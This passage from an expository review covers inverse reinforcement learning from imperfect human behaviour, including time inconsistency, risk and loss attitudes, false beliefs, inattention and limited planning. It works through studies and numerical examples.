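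The second experiment left out the earlier trips and the assurance about knowledge. People wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. They now mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than time inconsistency. The algorithm also ranked those explanations higher, because temptation fits the paths only within a narrow range of utilities. Its three leading explanations for each path matched people's.

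In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54 per cent thought that the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues call this a majority and compare it with the algorithm's 59 per cent. Their margin of 7 percentage points already includes an even split, and the usual 95 per cent margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would be about 14 points. The result is good evidence that many people do not simply count visits, but weak evidence that most people infer a preference for the cafe.

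Agreement with human judges shows that people find the algorithm's explanations natural, but not that the explanations are correct, because the walker is a figure on a map with no real preferences to check against. The judges also read the words "Donut" and "Vegetarian", and most people already have ideas about which is a temptation, whereas the algorithm had to find the temptation in the utilities. The judges and the algorithm could therefore reach the same answer for different reasons, and both could be wrong about a person who loves donuts and occasionally feels obliged to eat vegetables.

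Evans and colleagues assumed that people are good at reading one another in simple, familiar situations. Their priorities for later work include finding an alternative to human judgement.

A companion paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015), extends the method to people with limited ability to plan. It adds planners who estimate the value of actions through random simulations, and two kinds of greedy or myopic planner. A single short model covers all of them. The paper also adds a case of procrastination, and finds that an algorithm assuming optimal planning can make arbitrarily bad mistakes about what such people want. Kumar (2016) summarises the paper in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the research.

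Procrastination can mislead an observer about a person's preferences. Suppose doing a task has a disutility of 10 and each day of delay has a disutility of 1. To a naive hyperbolic discounter with *k* = 1 per day, the disutility is 10 if they do the task today but seems to be only 1 + 10/2 = 6 if they leave it until tomorrow. So they leave it, and the next day the comparison is the same. After 100 days, they have incurred a disutility of 100 to avoid one of 10. An observer who assumes a consistent planner with no discounting has to conclude that the task's disutility is more than 100, and that figure grows with every further day.

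### What a known discount function still hides

Evans and colleagues had to infer the discounting along with everything else. Skalse and Abate consider an observer who already knows the discount function, the noise parameter and the type of planner, and has unlimited data. They prove that when people do not discount exponentially, even this observer generally cannot find the policy that would be best under exponential discounting, the only kind that gives a consistent standard.

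The proof uses changes to the reward function that raise the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so Boltzmann choice stays the same. With a non-exponential discount function, such a change can still alter which action is best for a planner who discounts differently.

Suppose a hyperbolic discounter with *k* = 1 can either act now or wait for something that comes three steps later, at a weight of 1/4. Two reward functions make waiting better by exactly 1:

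| | Act now | Wait | Hyperbolic value of waiting | Value of waiting at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gain | 4 | 20 | 5 | 14.6 |
| A loss | −4 | −12 | −3 | −8.7 |

The first person gives up a small gain for a large one later, while the second puts off a small loss and suffers a large one later. Both wait with the same probability at any given β, so an observer could not tell them apart, however long they watched. A planner with a discount factor of 0.9 would wait in the first case and act now in the second. To help, a machine would need to know which person it was dealing with.

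Skalse and Abate prove two versions of the result. Under the first, if two discount functions differ at any delay that can occur, the result holds in at least one environment. The second requires the functions to differ at the first step, but it holds in nearly every environment, since it only needs one non-terminal state that the person can make more or less likely by choosing a different action. A hyperbolic discounter with *k* = 1 weights a reward one step away by 0.5, so the second version applies to every exponential standard except γ = 0.5. Both versions hold for naive, sophisticated and resolute planners.

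The proofs assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. The sum of hyperbolic weights (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on) grows without limit, so in an endless environment a steady reward could have infinite value, leaving the planner with no finite total to maximise.

This doesn't matter to an observer who only wants to predict the person in the same environment, because both reward functions give the same behaviour. The theorems also concern only one environment at a time. If the later outcome came after one step instead of three, waiting would be worth 10 against 4 for the gain and −6 against −4 for the loss, so the two people would act differently.

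Under the theorems, a second reward function always exists, but it need not be plausible. Evans and colleagues rule out many of the alternatives by allowing utilities only at restaurants, which is itself a normative assumption. Identifying the bias correctly therefore does not guarantee recovering the preference. This limit is milder than the one in the general impossibility theorem, where the planner is also unknown.

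### Foresight that changes with the situation

All of these models give a person one horizon or one discount function, but people plan less far ahead under time pressure, and a large loss can make them stop considering a line of action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on both effects and builds a model in which the depth of planning varies from moment to moment.

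They start from adversarial IRL. In this method, one network learns to tell human moves from a machine's moves, which yields a reward function, and a policy learns to earn that reward until its moves are hard to tell apart from the human ones. Kim and colleagues train several policies on one shared reward function. Each policy adds up the reward explicitly over a different number of steps and relies on a learned estimate for everything beyond. Its depth is therefore softer than the cut-off in the earlier example, since distant rewards still count through the estimate. After this training, another network, the router, learns how much weight to give each depth in each situation:

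P(a | s) = Σₕ p(h | s) πₕ(a | s)

Here πₕ is the policy with depth *h*, and p(h | s) is the weight that the router gives it in state *s*.

The data come from two computer tasks. In one, 52 people steered a pedestrian across a road within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. The model allowed depths of 2 to 10 steps for the pedestrians and 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for the drivers. Kim and colleagues kept some maps and traffic scenarios out of training and measured how often each model's most probable action matched the person's.

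| Model | Pedestrian | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One depth throughout | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

For the pedestrians, most of the gain over standard IRL comes from limiting the depth at all, while on the highway most comes from letting it vary. Direct imitation predicts best on both tasks, as expected of a method trained only to match people's actions, but it does not infer what they want.

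Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred depths with questionnaires. Among the pedestrians, people with more anxiety had less variable depths (a correlation of −0.30, p = 0.03), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 (p = 0.11) after adjusting for task scores. On the highway, more impulsive people changed their depth more when a car was close ahead (a correlation of 0.42, p = 0.003, after the same adjustment). This result is stronger, but it rests on a measure that agreed only weakly between training runs of the same model (0.17 to 0.28). The corresponding correlation for the pedestrians was −0.25 and not significant. Kim and colleagues explain the change of sign by noting that danger made planning shallower on the crossing and deeper on the highway, so impulsive people shifted further in the usual direction on both tasks.

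Modelling foresight improved predictions of how people acted on these tasks, but changed the inferred rewards much less. The rewards from the new model and from standard IRL correlated at about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers, which is close to the agreement between two training runs of the same method. As with the taxi drivers, nobody knows the true rewards, so the study cannot show which set of inferred rewards is closer to them.

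## Attitudes to risk and loss

The Bellman equation averages over possible outcomes, so a planner who follows it values a sure 55 the same as an even chance of 110 or nothing. Many people would take the sure 55, and some would accept less to avoid the gamble. Economists call this risk aversion, and people show it even when they know the exact probabilities.

Suppose someone can have 50 for certain, or toss a fair coin for 110 on heads and nothing on tails. The gamble is worth 55 on average, but the person takes the 50. An observer who assumes people maximise the average must treat this choice as a mistake, or conclude that the prize is worth less to the person than it seems.

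### Four explanations for one choice

A person may care less about each extra unit of money the more they have. Expected utility theory gives every outcome *x* a utility u(x) and averages the utilities, weighted by probability. If *u* flattens out as *x* grows, the person is risk averse. With a square-root utility, a sure 50 has a utility of √50 ≈ 7.07, while a 50% chance of 110 and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × √110 ≈ 5.24. This person would swap the gamble for any sure amount above 27.5.

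The person may instead look mainly at the worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so it equals the ordinary average when α = 1. At α = 0.5 it covers only the worst half, here tails, so the gamble is worth 0.

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Loss aversion means that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. For example, a person might choose between a sure 50 and a coin flip that pays 110 on heads and nothing on tails. If they think of the 50 as theirs, heads is a gain of 60 and tails a loss of 50. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 60 − 2.25 × 0.5 × 50 = 30 − 56.25 = −26.25, compared with 0 for keeping the 50.

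Finally, the person may think that heads has a chance of only 0.4, which makes the gamble worth 44. That is a false belief, a subject for the next section, but someone who knows the coin is fair can act in the same way. Prospect theory also includes probability weighting, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, use these formulas for values and weights (with the letters changed here to avoid a clash):

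v(x) = xᵃ for gains, and −λ(−x)ᵇ for losses

w(p) = pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)^(1/c)

The exponents *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so value grows more slowly than the size of the gain or loss, and λ sets the degree of loss aversion. With *c* = 0.57, a known chance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.40, so the gamble is again worth about 44. A chance of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.14, and a chance of 0.95 gets 0.76.

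These explanations matter most when the observer doesn't know what the prize is worth to the person. If the sure option is worth 50, an observer who assumes the person is risk-neutral concludes from the choice that the prize is worth less than 100. This upper limit rises to 125 if the person believes the chance is 0.4, to 162.5 under the loss aversion above, and to 200 under square-root utility. If the person attends only to the worst half of outcomes, the choice sets no upper limit.

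### Choices that separate them

Each of the following changes to the offer isolates one explanation.

| Offer | Square-root utility | Worst half only | Loss aversion | Believes heads is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Prize raised to 1,000 | gamble | 50 | gamble | gamble |
| 1,000 added to every outcome | gamble | sure amount | sure amount | sure amount |
| Person counts from nothing, not from 50 | 50 | 50 | gamble | 50 |
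| Prize on tails instead of heads | 50 | 50 | 50 | gamble |

Adding 1,000 to every outcome changes the choice under square-root utility because the curve is nearly straight between 1,000 and 1,110. Moving the prize to tails reveals a false belief that heads has probability 0.4, because someone who believes that must give tails 0.6. Someone who underweights a known even chance would choose the same way whichever side pays. A long shot would distinguish that person from the others. With *c* = 0.57, they would value a 5 per cent chance of 110 at about 15.5, and so take it over a sure 10.

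These tests assume that the observer knows the exact form of each explanation. Someone with the utility function u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/300) also takes the 50, but adding 1,000 to every outcome would never change their choice. They would also take a sure 250 over an even chance of any sum, because no prize has a utility above 1 and half of that is less than u(250) = 0.57. Someone with square-root utility would give up the 250 for an even chance of 10,000. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves more generally that, for behaviour over several steps, two utility functions can both fit what a person did and yet call for different first actions once the rewards change.

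An assistant that knows the true odds and chooses for this person would also act differently under each explanation. If the person has square-root utility, it would take the 50, but would accept such gambles if the person became rich. If the person cares only about the worst half of outcomes, it would refuse the gamble however large the prize. If the person has the odds wrong, it would explain that the coin is fair, or take the gamble. If the person is loss-averse, the right action depends on what they regard as already theirs. If the assistant also words the offer, its wording could change that reference point, and therefore the preference the assistant is meant to serve.

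### Inferring a risk measure from driving

Choosing a particular curve or a particular share of bad outcomes is a strong assumption. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, avoid choosing one by inferring a member of a whole family. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A risk measure ρ assigns a single number to an uncertain cost, and it is coherent if it meets four conditions:

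- an option that never costs more than another is never riskier;
- adding a fixed cost raises the risk by exactly that amount;
- multiplying all costs by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number;
- the risk of two costs together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

The ordinary average and CVaR both qualify. The third condition is strict, because someone who prefers a certain 50 to this gamble must also prefer a certain 5 million to an even chance of 11 million.

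A theorem makes the family usable for inference. A risk measure is coherent exactly when it equals the worst average cost over some fixed set of probability distributions:

ρ(Z) = max over q in 𝒫 of E_q[Z]

Majumdar and colleagues call the set 𝒫 the risk envelope. If it contains only the true probabilities, the person is risk neutral, and if it contains every possible distribution, the person plans for the worst case. CVaR at level 5/6, for example, allows tails a probability of up to 0.6, which makes the gamble worth 44. A single choice can't distinguish this caution from a belief that heads has a probability of 0.4. Moving the prize to tails can, because the cautious person's worst case then makes heads more likely, while the belief stays the same.

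The algorithm starts by allowing every distribution. It assumes that each observed action was the best one under the person's own risk measure, and uses this to calculate an upper limit on how risky the action can have seemed. Any distribution that puts the average cost above this limit can't be in the envelope, so the algorithm removes it. For example, a driver who follows another car closely can't be giving much weight to a future in which the car ahead keeps braking. After many actions, the remaining set still contains the true envelope and is often not much larger.

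All this requires knowing the costs. When they are unknown, a large gap between two cars could mean that the driver dislikes being close or fears sudden braking. Majumdar and colleagues separate the two explanations by timing. Once the car in front has made its move, there is briefly no uncertainty, so ordinary IRL can infer the costs from how the driver reacts. The algorithm then infers the risk envelope from how the driver prepares for the next move.

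They tested this on ten people who used a joystick to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without passing it. The car in front switched to a random new speed or direction every two seconds. One cautious driver fell back before each change and closed up again afterwards, which a risk-neutral model did not predict. The risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better for eight of the ten drivers, reducing the error by up to about 30 per cent. But for one driver it inferred an envelope that covered almost every distribution, and the error rose from 5.6 to 11.6. Because of that driver, the mean errors over all ten were nearly equal, at 5.85 for the risk-sensitive model and 5.96 for the risk-neutral one.

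In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), Singh, Lacotte and colleagues extend the method to drivers who plan over more than one move by the other car. Removing distributions step by step is intractable for these longer plans, so the researchers fit the cost weights and the envelope together, choosing the values that make the recorded driving most probable under a Boltzmann formula. With this approach, they can no longer guarantee that the inferred set contains the true set.

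Ten people drove in a realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds, the car in front carried on, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. One minute of driving was used for training and another for testing. The risk-sensitive model now predicted the following distance better for all ten people, by 2.6 to 22 per cent (about 11 per cent on average). The gain was largest for the most cautious drivers.

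For two of those cautious drivers, Singh and colleagues also report the inferred costs. The weights cover several features and add up to 1.

| Driver and model | Weight on being too close | Weight on falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| First driver, risk-sensitive | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| First driver, risk-neutral | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Second driver, risk-sensitive | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Second driver, risk-neutral | 0.19 | 0.23 |

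The first driver's weights are similar under both models, so most of the improvement comes from the envelope. The risk-neutral model cannot represent the second driver's caution, so it accounts for it through the costs. Compared with the other model, it infers a driver who minds being close two and a half times as much and minds falling behind only about a third as much. Nobody knows this driver's real costs, but the two models would lead to quite different instructions for an automated car.

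The drivers in both experiments were not told the probabilities. The first driver, who stayed about six car lengths back, behaved as if braking had a probability between 0.5 and 0.85, when it was 0.3. This may be caution that would remain if the odds were known, or discomfort at not knowing them, which economists call ambiguity aversion. It may also be an overestimate, since each person had only a few minutes to learn how the other car behaved. A coherent risk measure can represent all of these, which helps with prediction, but the driving data can't show which one explains the driver's behavior.

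### Robots with cautious partners

Kwon and colleagues use prospect theory to predict people's choices instead of inferring what they value. They take the rewards and probabilities as known, compute the value of each action with the formulas above, and put the results into the Boltzmann formula. As in the television example, the Boltzmann formula alone can't predict that people will usually pick the option with the lower average reward.

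In one online study, 30 people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Stopping meant a fine for lateness, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. Most people stopped when the light had a 95 per cent chance of turning red. Most also stopped when the chance was 5 per cent, even though accelerating then had the better average outcome. The two models did equally well at 95 per cent, but the prospect-theory model did much better at 5 per cent. When the options' average outcomes were far apart, people chose the better option 93 per cent of the time, so they were taking the stakes into account.

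In another task, people worked with a robot arm to build a tower of cups. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed four times in five, so it averaged 21. Most of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower. The usual probability weighting can't explain this, because overweighting a 20 per cent chance makes the unstable tower look better. The caution has to come from people valuing each extra point less as gains grow.

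The prospect-theory model's better fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because that model has more parameters and Kwon and colleagues scored each model of the tower choices on the same data they had fitted it to. Their significance test for the 50 people also has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the 30 parameter samples they drew when fitting, not the number of people.

A laboratory study with ten people gives more practical support. Participants built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials, and a robot that predicted they would choose the option with the higher average payoff kept reaching for the cup they wanted. When the robot used prospect theory to predict their choices, they finished sooner and its arm travelled less (both p < 0.05). They also said they preferred this robot, but that result was only marginally significant (p < 0.07).

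*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) fits a prospect-theory value function to behaviour over many steps. Singh and colleagues object that researchers using such methods must specify the form of the utility function and the risk measure in advance, which is hard to do for a new task.

### Is risk aversion a bias?

Shah and colleagues list risk aversion first among people's systematic biases. Kwon and colleagues call choosing the stable tower "suboptimal". Singh and colleagues study much the same tendency, but they call it a risk preference and want machines to be able to mimic it.

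Risk aversion is easiest to defend as a preference when it comes from curved utility. If the 50 pays the rent and anything more buys small comforts, taking the 50 is not a mistake. An IRL algorithm can represent this without a biased planner by assigning a reward of 7.07 to having 50 and 10.49 to having 110. Calling the laboratory participants' choices "suboptimal" assumes that only the average number of points matters. They had been encouraged to maximise their total points, which gives that standard some support, but they gave up an average of one point to avoid an 80 per cent chance of getting nothing.

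The case for calling risk aversion an error is stronger when the stakes are small. Singh and colleagues cite the economist Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem, which shows that if curved utility explains even slight risk aversion over moderate sums, it also implies absurd caution over large ones, such as preferring a sure 250 to an even chance of any sum. The case is also stronger when the choice is repeated. Over 100 independent coin tosses, the gambles pay 5,500 on average, while the sure amounts add up to 5,000. The chance that the gambles pay less is about 18 per cent, and even the worst half of possible totals averages about 5,060. Someone who cares only about the worst half should therefore accept all 100 gambles as a package, but will refuse each one if they consider it alone. Loss aversion is open to a further objection, because redescribing the same outcomes can reverse the choice.

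Some methods build loss aversion into training. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes "human-aware losses", which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced for training language models on human feedback. The method compares the model with a reference model and weights gains differently from losses, in line with prospect theory. It doesn't estimate what people would prefer if they were not loss averse.

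An algorithm that acts for someone has to treat that person's attitudes to risk and loss as either preferences or errors. Suppose it has correctly inferred that the person in the coin example values money in proportion to its amount but counts losses relative to the 50 at 2.25 times their size. If loss aversion is part of what the person wants, the algorithm should take the 50. If it is an error, the algorithm should drop the factor of 2.25 and take the gamble. The same choice arises for an automated car acting for the driver who stayed six car lengths back. With the same cost weights, the car can plan with the inferred envelope and keep that distance, or plan with the true probability of braking and drive closer. The choice requires another normative assumption, which more driving data can't supply.

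One kind of mistake can do much more harm than the other. If the algorithm respects caution that was really an error, the person loses 5 on average. If it overrules someone who really has square-root utility, it replaces a sure 50 with a gamble worth only 27.5 to them, a loss of 22.5. It should therefore take the gamble for them only if it is more than 82 per cent sure that the caution is a mistake.

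## False beliefs, limited attention and limited computation

Model error is a false belief about the present state of the world or the consequences of actions. For example, someone might turn down the coin toss because they wrongly believe heads comes up only 40 per cent of the time. Seeing enough tosses would correct this belief.

People can also know the facts but overlook some of them when deciding, or stop working out the consequences too soon. To an observer, their behavior can look just like that of someone who doesn't know the facts.

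### Kinds of false belief

One explanation of Beth's detour was that she falsely believed the noodle shop was open. Similarly, suppose the coffee is in the left drawer and the tea is in the right, and someone opens the left drawer. They may want coffee, or they may want tea and have the drawers mixed up.

The observer in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) applies Bayes' rule to every combination of goal and starting state after each action. The paper assumes that the person knows the true state, so an observer who wants to allow for mistakes has to pair goals with beliefs instead of starting states. If the two explanations start with equal weight, they still have equal weight after the person opens the left drawer. If the person then looks inside, shuts that drawer and opens the one on the right, nearly all the weight moves to the explanation that they want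 tea.

Seeing a situation accurately does not correct a false belief about what actions do. A driver who thinks a car brakes as well on ice as on a dry road can see their surroundings correctly and still crash, and the same belief will mislead them on every icy road.

People may also know which outcomes are possible but get the chances wrong. Shah and colleagues' overconfident demonstrator overrates the chance of whatever is most likely to happen next, and their underconfident one underrates it. Chan and colleagues have a formula for the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over chance events. The believed probabilities are the true ones raised to a power *n* and rescaled to add up to 1:

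believed T(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a)ⁿ / Σₛ″ T(s″ | s, a)ⁿ

At n = 1 the person's beliefs are correct. As *n* grows, the person becomes nearly certain of the likeliest outcome, and as *n* falls towards 0, all possible outcomes seem equally likely. To model optimism, Chan and colleagues instead multiply each true probability by exp(ω × the value of the outcome) before rescaling. A positive ω makes good outcomes seem likelier than they are, and a negative ω makes the person pessimistic.

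### Five steps beside a pit

Suppose the path to a goal runs beside a pit for five steps. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8, and a slip ends the walk and gives a reward of −10. A safe alternative gives a reward of 1. A person with n = 2 believes that each step succeeds with probability 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94. The error compounds over the five steps, so the person estimates a 0.74 chance of reaching the goal, when the true chance is 0.33.

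If the goal is worth *G*, the path is worth 0.33*G* − 6.7, but the person thinks it is worth 0.74*G* − 2.6 and takes it. An observer who thinks the person knows the odds infers that the goal is worth more than 23.6, while one who knows what the person believes can infer only that it is worth more than 4.9.

If the goal is worth 10, the person expects to gain about 4.8 from a path that is actually worth −3.4. A machine that inferred the goal was worth more than 23.6 would rate the path as a good choice and send the person down it again.

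Underconfidence has the opposite effect. With n = 0.5, the person believes the chance of success is 0.67 per step and 0.13 for the whole path, and takes the path only if the goal is worth more than about 74. An observer who sees the person refuse and assumes their beliefs are correct will conclude that the goal is worth less than 23.6.

An optimist's beliefs also depend on how much the goal is worth. With ω = 0.1, an optimist on the last step gives it a 0.95 chance of going right if the goal is worth 5, and 0.99 if it is worth 20. Under the illusion of control, the figure is 0.94 for both goals. The two biases differ more when success is unlikely. If a step goes right with probability only 0.2, the person with n = 2 puts the chance at 0.06, because the formula raises the probability of the likelier outcome, which is now the slip. The optimist, with a goal worth 20, puts it at 0.83. An observer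 can therefore estimate *n* on one task and use it on another with a different goal, but has to recalculate an optimist's beliefs for each reward function they consider.

An observer can sometimes infer useful rewards even when the demonstrator has the odds wrong. Shah and colleagues tested overconfident and underconfident demonstrators in simulated mazes with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. When the demonstrators made no random errors, an exact planning model without either bias inferred rewards good enough to earn 97.5 and 98.9 per cent of the maximum, compared with 98.1 per cent for a perfect demonstrator. Shah and colleagues suggest that knowing the best square is enough to do well in these mazes, and a demonstrator reveals that square by reaching it. In the pit example, however, the observer has to judge how much risk the goal is worth, which depends on the odds the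 person had in mind.

### Inferring the rules a person believes in

The formula for the illusion of control has a single number to fit, but a person may be wrong about the effects of actions in ways that no such formula describes. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer the transition probabilities that the person believes, which they call the internal dynamics. They start with tasks whose rewards they know and look for the beliefs under which the person's actions would have made sense.

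Only the choice of action is evidence of the person's belief. The outcome reflects how the world works, and the person may have expected something else. The method assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1. It computes the values from a Bellman equation that uses the believed probabilities instead of the true ones and a smoothed version of the maximum. Each training task has its own rewards and therefore its own values, but all the tasks share one set of beliefs. The algorithm adjusts beliefs and values together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, with a penalty wherever the values violate the equation. It can then use the beliefs it has found to infer rewards on new tasks by ordinary IRL.

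One training task is not enough to identify what a person believes their actions do. If the person always steers towards the same target, a belief that every action leads straight there would explain anything they do. Tasks with different targets rule this out, since one action cannot lead straight to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also try restricting the possible beliefs by assuming that the person only mixes up the actions, for example by expecting "left" to do what "down" does.

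They tested the method on simulated people in a 7-by-7 grid whose buttons did not do what those people expected. The inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of training tasks grew, and were easier to find when the buttons were scrambled the same way everywhere. Standard IRL, which assumed correct beliefs, failed to learn the simulated people's rewards, but learned them accurately when given the inferred beliefs. Another algorithm, which estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. The known rewards in the training tasks are the normative assumption that makes the two-stage method work.

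Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The training tasks were nine landing sites, with five attempts at each. From 100 random settings of the game's physics, the algorithm chose the one that best explained the play. That setting was slower than the real game, which fits players who misjudge gravity. Reddy and colleagues then used this setting to help the players. For each key press, the system worked out where the player expected the craft to go and took the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (both p < 0.0001). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

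This is good evidence that the inferred physics is useful, but only indirect evidence that the players believed in it. Someone who knows how fast the craft falls but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and the study had no comparison with help that only slowed it down. Reddy and colleagues also raise the possibility that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too much computation. The study did not infer any real person's preferences, since every player had the same known goal.

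### Leaving things out of account

A driver may know that a road is icy and still not think about it. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who considers only some of the objects on the road. The driver makes the best plan for a road that contains those objects and nothing else, then follows it on the real road. Considering a set of objects *C* is worth whatever this plan really earns, minus 1 for each object in the set. The probability that the driver considers *C* is:

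P(C) ∝ exp(value of C + Σᵢ λᵢ × number of objects of type *i* in C)

The weights λ are the attentional biases. A driver from a snowy region might have a positive weight for ice and notice it even where it does not matter, while a driver from southern California might have a negative one. The method assumes the reward function is known and estimates these weights from recorded drives. For each candidate set of weights, it computes how probable the recorded driving is under each set of objects the driver might have considered, and averages over those sets. It then keeps the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

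Banerjee and colleagues first tried this on 1,000 simulated drivers in a small grid, with 125 drives each. The reward was 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting a traffic cone, and −100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the drive. Ice made the car slip sideways with probability 0.4. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well but did poorly on parked cars. Noticing a parked car that the driver would otherwise be certain to hit is worth nearly 200, because a crash also forfeits the reward for reaching the goal. The simulated weights ran only from −50 to 50, so drivers with very different weights all noticed the car and drove alike. Real drivers sometimes overlook things that can kill them, and this model can represent that only with much larger biases.

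They also tested whether a reward function alone could explain the behaviour of a driver who tends to ignore ice. They gave an IRL algorithm the true rewards and let it fit a bonus for driving on ice, the noise and the discount factor. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often. The best-fitting IRL driver crossed one and largely avoided the other, drove more erratically and sometimes missed the goal. The researchers picked this single scenario to make the point, but it shows that an observer cannot always explain inattention as an odd preference.

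The largest test used ten traffic scenes from recordings of real roads. The 215 simulated drivers were copies of one trained driving network that could see only one other vehicle at a time, and they had biases about how the other vehicles were moving. About 12 minutes of driving per driver was enough to recover the weights reliably.

In all these tests, the simulated drivers chose what to consider exactly as the method assumes, which is the easiest case for it. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tried it on human driving. The simulated drivers also fix what they will consider at the start and never notice anything new on the way. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring biases and rewards together for later work.

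### Stopping the search early

People can consider every object in a scene and still fail to see where a series of moves will end. For example, in a maze where each key works only once, a red gem might lie behind two locked doors and a yellow gem in the open. Someone picks up one key, opens the first door on the way to the red gem, and gets stuck at the second.

An observer who assumes full planning will think this person wanted the yellow gem. Suppose someone who had planned the whole route to the red gem would waste the key on this door only 2 per cent of the time, while someone after the yellow gem would open it on a whim 10 per cent of the time. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person wanted the red gem is now 0.02 / 0.12, or 17 per cent. But if people who want the red gem open the door half the time, because they don't plan as far as the second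 door, the probability is 0.5 / 0.6, or 83 per cent.

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) build a planner that makes such mistakes. It examines possible future states one at a time, favouring those for which the distance covered plus the estimated distance to the goal is small. After a random number of states it stops, carries out the partial plan it has found, then searches again. Its estimate of the remaining distance, which a planner with a short horizon lacks, keeps guiding it towards a goal its search has not reached. If the estimate ignores locked doors, it can also lead the planner into a dead end.

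The observer keeps a collection of guesses about the person's goal and current plan, drops those that fit badly, and extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it, which saves a great deal of computation. In mazes with three gems, the method ranked the true goal first in 74 per cent of cases by the time it had seen three-quarters of the path. Ordinary Bayesian IRL got 33 per cent, no better than guessing, because its planning calculation did not converge. A version of Bayesian IRL that received the recorded paths in advance got 80 per cent, though it gave the true goal a lower probability (0.42 against 0.61). Since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the imperfect paths with their own planner, these results are better evidence about how much computation the methods need than about how people think. In a fairer test, using paths from five real people, the method identified their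 goals 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in a puzzle with five possible words.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a later version that uses limited search to estimate the value of each action, then applies the Boltzmann formula to those estimates, so the modeled person can both plan badly and choose erratically.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two other mistakes to limited search. A person may carry out an action they did not intend, or may briefly mistake the goal, as when someone spelling "pear" with lettered blocks stacks "paer". The researchers showed people animations of such mistakes and asked them to name the goal. In the maze, as soon as the first door opened, 18 people recognised that the walker wanted the red gem, even though it was now out of reach. The Boltzmann model's inference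 shifted towards the yellow gem. Across all the animations, the full model's answers correlated with people's at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in the word puzzle.

The Boltzmann model did well on planning mistakes in the word puzzle, where the builder could undo them in a move or two, so a noise model can approximate bad planning if the mistakes are brief. Alanqary and colleagues use how long a mistake lasts to distinguish slips from planning failures. Someone who leaves the house without their keys may have made a slip if they turn back after one step, but probably forgot to plan for the keys if they get as far as the bus stop.

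### Not knowing, not thinking of it, not working it out

A person who walks beside the pit may not know it is there, may know but not think of it, or may think of it and fail to work out how five small risks add up. An observer who sees them take the path only once cannot tell which of these explanations is right.

Asking the person beforehand to name the dangers on the route would show whether they know about the pit. The question also acts as a reminder, so someone who knew about the pit but wasn't thinking of it will now take it into account. Someone who cannot combine the risks will still take the path, but would reconsider if told that the total chance is 0.33, and would judge a single-step path correctly. Making the pit deeper also helps distinguish ignorance from inattention. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, people are more likely to notice a danger when ignoring it would do more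 harm, whereas someone who has never heard of the pit will walk on as before. A fall should teach that person that the pit exists, but an inattentive person may fall in again.

Whether the diagnosis changes the inferred preference depends on what went into the person's plan. The table gives the minimum value the goal must have for someone who takes the path. The people with limited search know the true odds but treat every step past the end of their search as safe.

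| The person | Believed chance of success | Goal is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Works out all five steps correctly | 0.33 | 23.6 |
| Works out two steps | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Has the illusion of control (n = 2) | 0.74 | 4.9 |
| Works out one step | 0.80 | 3.8 |
| Does not think of the pit | 1 | 1 |
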